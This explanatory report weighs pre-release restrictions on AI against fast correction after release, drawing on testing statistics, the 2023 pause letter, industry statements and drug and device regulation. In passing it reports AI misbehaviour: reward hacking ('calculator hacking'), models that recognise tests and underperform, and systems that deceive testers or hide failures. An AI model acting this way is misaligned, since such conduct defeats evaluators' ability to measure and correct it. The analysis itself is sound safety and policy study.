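# Do restrictions on AI development before release reduce later harm, or does fast correction after release make AI safe?

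## What is being compared, and what evidence could decide it

Developers and governments can work on an AI system's safety before and after its release. Before release, a developer can train the system to refuse dangerous requests, test it, or hold it back, and a legislature can require any of these. After release, the developer can watch how the system fails among real users and correct it, sometimes within hours. Most AI companies do some of both, and the dispute is over how much each contributes to safety. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models reflected the view that rules and safety work before release reduce the harm a system later does. Advocates of early release argue that lasting safety comes from corrections made after release, and that delaying release mostly delays what developers learn from it.

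An upstream restriction is a rule, test, training method or delay applied before a system is released or widely used. Alignment work, the effort to make a system act in line with the intentions and values of the people it serves, counts as an upstream restriction when it happens in training. So does an approval gate, which requires a product to satisfy an authority or pass a set test before anyone may sell or use it. Deployment feedback is information about a system's failures in real use that its maker uses to correct the system. A feedback loop is the cycle of use, detection, correction and renewed use, and it is tight when the cycle is short. Iterative deployment means releasing systems in steps and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer.

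In this report, "upstream" refers only to time, so a law that makes a small app company test its chatbot before launch is an upstream restriction even though the company is near the end of the supply chain. Policy writing often uses the word for a place in that chain, where the maker of a model is upstream of the firm that builds a product on it. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, lists seven kinds of actor, from chip designers to end users, and counts chips, cloud computing and data as upstream.

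### From training to general release

| Stage | Who meets the system | Restrictions possible | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers | Limits on what to build; choice of data and training method | None from real use |
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and any computers they connect it to | Tests before staff get access; security against theft | Failures in the company's own work |
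| Limited release | Chosen customers or testers | Caps on users, tools and permitted tasks | Failures among a small, unrepresentative public |
| General release | Anyone | Few remain; the maker can still filter, patch or withdraw | Failures across the full range of use |

Harm can start well before the last row. A dangerous model that a laboratory decides not to release still exists on its computers. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), warns that someone may steal such a model or release it by accident. The article cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example.

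The two approaches overlap in practice. A limited release restricts a system and also produces feedback about it. Some pre-deployment evaluations (tests of a model's abilities or behaviour before release) use data from earlier deployments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each one off at a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model then graded the replies for misbehaviour. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by a route its designers did not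 intend. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate measured after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

### Two claims about feedback

People who argue for learning from use may be making one of two claims. The strong claim is that feedback is enough on its own, so restrictions before release add little or nothing. The weak claim is that feedback is also needed, because some failures appear only in use. Hardly anything in the case for restriction conflicts with the weak claim. CFG itself cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users, and ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its launch. It concludes that rules should start even earlier, before anyone develops the riskiest systems.

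A failure that surfaced only after release therefore supports the weak claim but is not evidence for or against the strong one. Supporting the strong claim requires a case in which a lightly tested product did no more harm over its life than a comparable product that was carefully tested.

### The arithmetic of testing and fixing

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *np* reaches the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than *p* therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Doctors use the same rule to estimate how common a complication could be when they have not yet seen one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not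 yet occurred* that when surgeons report no complications in *n* operations, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, one in 1,000 takes 2,995, and one in 100,000 takes 299,572. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a widely cited public set of 520 adversarial prompts, a tester can conclude only that its failure rate is below about one in 174. For cars, the trials are miles driven, and measuring safety by deaths requires hundreds of millions of them.

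Even these totals assume favourable conditions. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and the variants tend to pass or fail together. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, a test provides about 29% as much information as it would if the prompts were independent. Finding no failures in one population of requests also puts no limit on the failure rate in another, unless there is reason to think the two are similar. And some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness.

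The 3/*p* rule deals with a failure the tester can already name, while *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. Its method tracks an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. A developer can use the limit to justify when to release. The probability at that point is small but usually above zero, so new kinds of failure may still appear after release.

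After release the interest shifts from confidence to the number of people affected. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries multiplied by the probability of failure in each. Spread over time, this becomes the harm formula:

expected cases = *p* × uses per day × days until the maker has found and fixed the failure

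If a failure occurs once per million uses, a product with 100 million uses a day will have 100 cases a day, or about 400 in all if its maker needs four days to find and fix the problem. To rule out a failure rate this high before release, the developer would have needed about 3 million trials without a failure, which is roughly 43 minutes of the product's traffic. Those trials would produce an average of three failures on the flawed system, with a 5% chance of none.

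Passing that test still leaves open any failure rate up to one per million, or up to 100 cases a day at 100 million uses a day. Over four days, that is 400 million uses and up to 400 cases. To be 95% confident that the expected total over those four days is below one case, a developer would need 1.2 billion clean trials, three times the number of uses. Fast correction is appealing at such volumes. But the terms of the formula multiply, so lowering the failure rate still helps when correction is fast. Training that makes the failure ten times rarer reduces 400 cases to 40, fixing it in one day reduces them to 100, and doing both reduces them to 10. For ordinary failures, this is a good argument for the weak claim but a poor one for the strong claim.

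The formula is a first approximation that treats uses as independent and *p* as fixed. These assumptions fail when people attack the system on purpose. Once someone posts a way around its safeguards, the method spreads, and *p* rises while the maker is still working on the repair. Rare failures also tend to take longer to notice, so a small *p* often comes with a large number of days.

### When one failure is too many

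A count of 400 is tolerable only if each case is mild. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day, and that the relevant measure for the gravest risks is the chance of at least one failure. That chance is 1 minus the probability that every query passes. If a model fails on one query per billion and handles 100 million queries a day, the chance reaches 95% within thirty days. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events at large scale as "eventual certainties".

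The maker cannot begin repairing this failure until the first case has happened, on average ten days after release. Putting only the four-day repair time into the harm formula gives 0.4 of a case, which is too low because the formula counts days from release. Even a one-minute repair would come after the first case. Any failure that is discovered only through harm therefore causes at least one case, and even if one case can kill thousands of people, fast correction can prevent only the cases after it.

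Running more tests doesn't solve the problem either, since the 3/*p* rule requires 3 billion clean trials for a one-in-a-billion failure. Kaur calculates that if testing is limited to 100,000 trials and the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result shifts the odds between that rate and half of it by less than a factor of two. Two methods partly get around this limit. The first is to measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, instead of only recording whether it does, and to extrapolate from the worst queries. Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The second is to use skilled attackers. By Kaur's figures, if a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt provides as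 much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. Both methods require someone to have thought of the danger beforehand.

### Five conditions for feedback to work

Feedback reliably contains a failure when the failure is visible, attributable to the system, reversible and small at first, and when someone has reason to fix it. Much of this list comes from older literature on hazardous technology. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other dangers. They considered trial and error necessary in any complex decision, and described where it fails.

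Harm can take years to become visible. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and the damage grew during that time. The cause of a harm is also harder to identify when there are many possible causes. Morone and Woodhouse counted more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use, far too many to monitor one by one. LawAI finds a similar difficulty with psychological harm from chatbots, because many things affect a person's mental health and the companies often hold the only data on use.

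Some harm cannot be undone. A contaminated aquifer may need centuries to recover, and nobody can rerun an election to remove the effect of a fake video. Open-weight models raise a similar problem because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers have more control over how large the harm is at first, since a limited release keeps the first failures few. They lose that protection if the product reaches 100 million people on its first day, or if a single failure spreads faster than anyone can respond, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

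Fast correction also requires a motive, because a company that learns of a failure promptly may still leave it in place if it faces no pressure to fix it. The losses from a failure fall first on its victims, as LawAI observes, and many have injuries too small to justify a lawsuit or no money for a lawyer. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2* proposes liability rules that would give developers a financial reason to deal with safety problems first.

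Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee a good repair. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test data from a command and control program whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed early, so each later repair removes less risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except to run the program for a long time without trouble. Their data came from software testing, but the reasoning applies to any process of finding and fixing faults.

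### What each view predicts

The two views predict different results for two comparable products, one that had to meet strict safety requirements before release and one that had to meet looser ones. If restrictions are what reduce harm, the less restricted product should cause more harm per use at launch, and its total harm should stay higher after its maker has made corrections. If fast correction is what makes AI safe, any gap at launch should close quickly, and the less restricted product may end up safer because its maker saw more failures sooner. Advocates of fast correction would add that people go without a useful product while restrictions delay it, a loss that a fair comparison also has to count.

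The weak claim implies that strict gates should make little difference to total harm where the five conditions hold, and a large difference where several of them fail. If so, supporters of either general view could find examples that seem to confirm it.

Comparing harm before and after a new rule is misleading. Legislators often act after an unusually bad period, and harm would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. The number of users also changes between the two periods. If the rule requires companies to report failures, the recorded total can rise while the real total falls. Comparisons are difficult even within one company. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour across successive ChatGPT models and found that the rates often varied more during one model's life than they changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI also updated the standing instructions it gives its models, which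 made the comparison harder still. A long safe record is ambiguous too. Morone and Woodhouse thought that the absence of catastrophes in the United States might reflect luck, harm that had yet to emerge, one-off responses to particular dangers, or deliberate regulation, and they could not tell which from the record alone.

Natural experiments and controlled experiments provide better evidence. In a natural experiment, similar products face different rules for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are, for instance because two countries' regulators work at different speeds. This comes closest to the imagined pair of products, provided that the countries do not also differ in how they use the product or record harm. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide which systems get a restriction and hold everything else steady. This shows cause and effect clearly, but usually in a laboratory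 and over a short time.

Incident records, the third kind of evidence, document real harm and can show how a failure happened, how long it lasted and which of the five conditions was missing. They seldom give a rate, because few record how many uses went well. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials. Without the total number of uses, 400 reported failures could mean one in a million uses or one in a thousand.

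## The 2023 pause proposal and the argument over learning by iteration

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

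During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit whether developers followed them. The protocols would have to ensure that a system was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing models more accurate, easier to interpret and better aligned. Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The institute cited as precedents human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous.

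The proposal restricted training, so it would have taken effect earlier in development than a test or licence required for release. It set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it, and it left open what should happen if the protocols were not ready in time. The leading laboratories kept training larger models. Nobody can measure what the pause would have achieved, and the dispute has mainly been about how people learn to make a new technology safe.

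### Belrose's reply

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, wrote one of the more detailed replies later in 2023. She began by observing that people almost never get a complex system exactly right on the first try. Software has bugs and cars have design flaws, so engineers repeatedly evaluate how the system behaves and correct it. Belrose argued that alignment needs the same process. A pause would have confined researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well, so they would have had few new failures to learn from.

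Belrose drew her historical evidence from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked mostly on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She judged that little of this work helped with later systems. The methods that did help came from experiments on real language models. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The comparison gives her argument some support, but a pause in 2023 would still have left researchers with GPT-4, a much richer subject than anything they had before 2020. If the open letter was right that even the makers of such systems could not understand them, researchers still had much to learn from studying GPT-4.

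Belrose was also optimistic about applying corrections, because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts those numbers in small steps to improve performance. Parents and animal trainers cannot do this with a brain. Critics answered that being able to read the numbers did not mean understanding them, and that existing techniques could not reliably distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had only learned to behave well in its training environment.

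A pause might also make progress more abrupt. Belrose attributed almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to a "fast takeoff", a rise in ability too sudden for people to evaluate and correct each system. Most pause proposals would stop the training of larger models but let chip development continue. She expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, which would multiply it by 16 in ten years and by 256 in twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, an effect known as a hardware overhang.

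By the same formula, a six-month pause allows improvement by a factor of 2^(0.5/2.5), or about 15%. The true figure would be higher, because companies would also buy more chips and find better algorithms during the pause. Even so, the overhang is a much stronger objection to a ten-year pause than to the six-month pause in the letter, unless "at least 6 months" turned into years.

Belrose also expected work to move abroad, because she thought any realistic pause would cover only some countries. The least cautious researchers would leave for foreign laboratories, other governments would try to attract AI investment, and some developers would continue illegally, using computers in countries without a pause. Progress would then depend more on the people who cared least about safety. She opposed a global pause too, because the powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.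 Her forecasts about relocation are plausible, but she based them on how governments and companies tend to behave and had no measured case of an AI rule driving work elsewhere.

### Pausing when a test finds danger

A conditional pause would avoid some of these drawbacks. Developers would keep improving their models until one reached a set level of danger on agreed evaluations, and would continue only after showing that the danger will not materialise. One suggested trigger was a model that could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to replicate itself without human help.

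With a conditional pause, researchers could study more powerful models before development stopped, and seeing those models in use would leave them with less to guess about misuse. Supporters also expected it to be politically easier than an immediate pause, since no company would have to give up anything at first, and they thought clear signs of danger would make governments willing to pause for longer.

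The outcome then depends on how well evaluations measure what a model can do. Capabilities are easier to test for than rare misbehaviour, because one success shows that a model can do a task. Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it badly, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level of capability that would cause harm, though this would also stop some safe models.

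The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, with 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. This reverses the default of a conditional pause, which allows development until someone finds evidence of danger.

### OpenAI's continuity premise and the dispute over GPT-2

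OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues that the value of early release depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at general cognitive work, to arrive in one sudden break from earlier systems. In that case, developers can only practise for its arrival, and they learn about safety by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, so release contributes to safety.

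This is a version of the weak claim about feedback. OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it may limit some future models to trusted users or controlled settings. It warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones and for new training methods. That is a large concession, because the argument for learning from each release depends on most of the lessons carrying over.

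Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned the same assumption in an interview for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. Even if progress in the laboratory is continuous, a company that releases one model a year gives its users a year's progress all at once. Steady growth can also take a model past the point where a particular kind of attack becomes practical.

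OpenAI cited GPT-2 as its example of outsized caution. In February 2019 it announced the model and gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, then the full model months after that.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was closely involved in those decisions and rejects the company's account of them. Nolan reported him as saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which is what the company now calls iterative deployment. He also said that none of that caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. The order of events supports him, because OpenAI released GPT-2 partially before releasing it in full, but it can't show whether the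 delay prevented any harm. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, but in early 2019 nobody had seen the public use anything like it.

Brundage was more worried about the standard of proof. He thought OpenAI's account encouraged the company to treat concerns as alarmist and to keep releasing models unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, that evidence would come too late. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute also objected that gradual release may expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them.

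### Older arguments about anticipation and resilience

David Collingridge described the general problem as a dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its effects to choose the right changes. By the time the effects are clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of restriction can use the dilemma as a reason to act early, and advocates of feedback can use it to argue that early rules are guesses. Collingridge recommended choices that remain easy to correct. By that standard, a model that runs only on its maker's computers is a better choice than an open-weight one.

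In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means being able to cope with dangers once they appear, and to recover. Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, because people who face great uncertainty cannot tell which of many possible dangers will prove real, and preventing the wrong ones uses up resources they will need for the others. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger with confidence and know how to prevent it. His conditions for anticipation are nearly the opposite of the five conditions for feedback to work. Neither set covers the difficult case of a danger that is both hard to predict and impossible to reverse.

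Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the idea of resilience to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, and this would leave time to notice problems and respond. They recommend stronger defences for the systems attackers would target and better monitoring of how AI fails in use. They also oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands, which they think would make society more fragile. Much of their argument depends on slow adoption, but a cyberattack that needs only one user could happen before the rest of the economy adopts the tool.

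In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the blogger and chartered engineer prof serious (2026) warns that uncertainty about a technology can justify restrictions that then prevent the experiments needed to reduce it. The essay also applies Collingridge's worry about entrenchment to regulation, since engineers may build a system around a rule and find the design hard to undo after the rule has lost its purpose. As an alternative, prof serious proposes an observatory with access to usage data and reports of incidents and near misses, and with enough expertise to interpret them. It would communicate directly with authorities that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use.

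This proposal requires a good deal of preparation before release. Lawmakers would have to give the observatory access to company data and give some authority the power to act before the harm appeared. The essay also supports intervening before anyone suffers, based on evidence from tests and near misses. But prof serious opposes binding rules based on conjecture, so a great deal depends on how much evidence it takes to turn a conjecture into what the essay calls a "credible technical basis".

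### Whether companies have a reason to fix failures

Fast correction after release requires companies that want to fix problems. On 15 September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that competition and liability give AI companies enough reason to act on safety individually, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had urged the industry to pace development of the most capable models. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) placed Zuckerberg closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

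Zuckerberg argued that trust and alignment become selling points because people will not want an agent that departs from their instructions, and because companies face legal liability if their systems cause harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). As an example, he said Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its competitors to do the same. He also supported using independent evaluators.

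These incentives are strongest for failures that customers notice. A customer has good reason to abandon an agent that deletes the wrong files. The same customer may be satisfied with an agent that follows instructions to defraud someone else, and the victim can then rely only on liability law, with the limits that LawAI pointed out. The Muse example supports a narrower conclusion than Zuckerberg drew from it. It shows that a company may voluntarily delay a release, which is an upstream restriction, but it is not evidence of how well companies correct failures afterwards. It is also a single case described by the company's own chief executive, so it gives little idea of how often companies release products they have doubts about. The 2023 letter rested on the opposite view of incentives, that competition had locked the laboratories in a race.

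Zuckerberg's separate objection to holding models back concerns power. In The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticises laboratories that train more advanced models without releasing them, and says he worries more about a few people controlling something so capable. If he is right, a restriction on release could reduce accidents and still leave the world less safe. He evidently accepts some delay, given what Meta did with Muse.

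### When the problem stays hidden

Some of the most direct critics of learning by iteration think it usually works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) observes that most technical fields advance by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong. He reasons that if alignment can advance this way too, humanity probably survives advanced AI. He concludes that most of the danger lies in situations where iteration fails, so research meant to prevent extinction should concentrate on those. These include a sudden jump in ability and a system that behaves well to deceive its testers, but Wentworth spends most of the essay on failures that require neither.

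One of his examples is a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before. He thinks RLHF works in a similar way, because people systematically overlook some mistakes, and training on their ratings favours those mistakes over the ones they catch. Under the harm formula, if training on reported failures halves the failure rate but the remaining failures take 40 days to find instead of four, the expected number of cases rises fivefold, from 400 to 2,000.

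Other problems stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator, sharing the working design with the world, and never asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Leaded gasoline, his historical example, made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on the population showed only after decades of widespread use. The example supports his point less well than he suggests, because workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s and the industry had a commercial reason to discount that warning.

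The leaded gasoline example also counts against requiring approval before release. Wentworth says a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm, and no ordinary test before sale does that. A regulator, like the maker, may miss a failure that nobody thinks to look for. Wentworth's argument therefore weakens the case for fast correction but does not show that a six-month pause or a set of tests would do better. It supports research that makes hidden problems visible, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

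Critics of the essay argued that competition already disciplines organisations that hide their problems, because a company that deceives its customers loses them to a healthier one. In a later exchange, Wentworth agreed that market pressure can work, provided enough customers can recognise the problem. This also limits Zuckerberg's argument, because a company doesn't lose sales over a failure that stays hidden.

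They also objected that the essay offers a false choice between iteration that works and iteration that fails. Methods such as RLHF fix some problems and hide others, and a moderate improvement could be enough if the task is moderately difficult. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are rare. He argued that companies will fix visible problems anyway for commercial reasons, so extra research on those problems would seldom make the difference between survival and disaster. That reply depends on how difficult alignment is, and Wentworth supported it with analogies. It is also hard to reconcile with his belief that relying on iteration is almost certain to fail, because if that is true, the easy cases hardly matter.

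*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) applies his objections to an imagined case. Specialists closely watch a system of roughly human ability that can run as thousands of copies, and they try to make it fully corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The essay puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. These numbers are one writer's intuitions. Wentworth and his critic both expect the project to fail, but only Wentworth is sure of it. His reason is that training can reward a system for answers that look corrigible, but cannot directly select for the reasoning behind them.

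### Learning from experiments and learning from use

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, when a failure would be catastrophic. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. For instance, researchers can build a small model with a deliberate flaw and practise finding and removing it.

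Experiments like this let researchers iterate without releasing a model. Belrose's argument requires that researchers have access to models stronger than GPT-4, which a developer can provide inside the laboratory. Her argument therefore counts against a halt in training but hardly at all against a strict test before public release. OpenAI's argument also requires that real use reveal failures that experiments miss. Williams and colleagues' badly wrong forecast of "calculator hacking" is some evidence that it does.

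Laboratory work has another weakness, which Christiano regards as institutional. Nothing forces a company to solve a problem it has found in an experiment before it builds a stronger system. Public anger or a lawsuit may force a fix after release. A rule requiring the company to resolve certain findings before going further could force one earlier, and a conditional pause is roughly such a rule.

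Most of the premises in this debate are empirical, though the people who rely on them have seldom tested them directly.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research on weaker models teaches little about stronger ones | Belrose | How well methods developed on one generation of models work on the next |
| Abilities change little between one release and the next | OpenAI | Scores on dangerous tasks for successive releases |
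| A pause moves work to less careful developers | Belrose | Movement of staff, money and computing after one country tightens its rules |
| Restrictions prevent people from learning about risks | prof serious | What researchers discover about comparable products under strict and loose rules |
| Customers and courts punish unsafe products enough | Zuckerberg | Whether companies also fix failures that harm only outsiders |
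| Training on human ratings hides failures as well as removing them | Wentworth | Independent searches for unreported failures before and after such training |

Evidence of this kind would not settle who bears the burden of proof. Belrose placed it on those who want a moratorium, because societies do not pause most new technologies, while the 2023 letter placed it on developers. One way to compare these positions is to ask how probable a danger must be to justify a delay. If *H* is the size of the harm, *C* is the loss caused by the delay, and *r* is the share of the expected harm that the delay prevents, then delay is worthwhile when the probability of the danger exceeds *C*/(*rH*). If the delay prevents half the expected harm, the threshold is 0.2% for a harm 1,000 times as large as the loss from delay, and 50% for a harm four times as large. Belrose's main claim is that a pause would increase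 the expected harm, making *r* negative, in which case no probability of danger would justify one. People who agree about *r* may still disagree about *C* and *H*, because they have to decide how to weigh a remote chance of mass death against delayed benefits.

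## Drugs and medical devices: approval before sale

In medicine, governments place the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. Researchers can draw on decades of records to compare the later safety problems of drugs and devices that passed a strict review, a lighter one or a hurried one. Almost no modern drugs skipped review altogether, so these comparisons are mostly evidence about how strict review should be, rather than whether to require it.

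### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Before 1962, the United States had a weaker approval requirement for new drugs. A company had to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, but not that it worked, and could start selling it unless the agency refused within 180 days. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drugs of doubtful value that companies were selling at unusually high prices. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that the hearings would have led to a law without the thalidomide episode of 1961 and 1962.

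Thalidomide was a sedative that European doctors also gave to women for morning sickness. Many women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with severely deformed limbs. The FDA kept the drug off the American market under the existing safety rule, but some doctors received it for experimental use with little oversight.

Thalidomide is one of the clearest cases for restriction before release. The birth defects were permanent, and they appeared months after the mother took the pill, when doctors had already prescribed it to many other women. But the FDA's delay protected Americans partly because patients elsewhere were already taking the drug. FDA reviewers had not discovered the danger to unborn children and were still asking the company for more safety evidence when reports of the birth defects arrived from Europe.

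The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, removed the 180-day limit and prohibited the sale of a new drug until the FDA had found it safe and effective for its intended use. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. A provision more relevant to thalidomide extended regulation back to the first human tests. Companies had to submit their plans for testing a drug on people, along with the results of laboratory and animal tests, and the FDA could halt or change a trial at any point.

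### Evidence that arrives after approval

Even a good trial is small compared with later use. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000 by the 3/*p* rule, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million patients. Trials also tend to exclude people who are very ill or who take several other medicines. An article in Psychiatric Times supported giving the FDA more power to intervene after approval because wider use reveals reactions and interactions that limited experimental use does not.

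Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence once a product is on sale. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the main sources for devices. In the US, manufacturers must report problems to the FDA's MAUDE database, and doctors may also report them. In Europe, manufacturers that take corrective action must issue field safety notices, which national regulators publish. Depending on how serious a problem is, the response may be a stronger warning on the label, a recall, or withdrawal from the market.

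This is deployment feedback, and it has operated alongside approval before sale for decades, with the usual defects of incident records. A 2012 systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, covers a study of British devices in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. Over the same years, the British regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of the increase probably came from changes in reporting. The researchers also asked manufacturers for details of 192 devices that had been the subject of an alert, including the clinical data behind their approval, and received them for only four.

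### Lighter review in Europe

For years, the EU and the United States applied different standards to the same kinds of device. Companies could sell a device in the EU if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). In the United States, makers of the riskiest new devices generally had to provide clinical evidence that the devices worked. But even under the strictest American procedure, only a minority of manufacturers had to run randomised, blinded trials, according to the commentary *From Registry to Reality*.

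Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received EU approval between 2005 and 2010, and searched regulators' databases for later safety alerts and recalls. Of the 232 devices that reached the EU market first, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 that reached the American market first. After adjusting for time, medical field, regulatory pathway and company size, they calculated a hazard ratio of 2.9, meaning that at any given time an EU-first device was about 2.9 times as likely to have its first alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

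The result fits the view that stricter review reduces later safety problems, but the two groups of devices may already have differed before review. Companies choose where to apply, and a company with weak evidence has reason to apply first where regulators require less. The sample also includes only devices that obtained EU approval. The American group therefore omits devices that went on sale in the United States, failed there and never reached Europe, which makes that group look safer.

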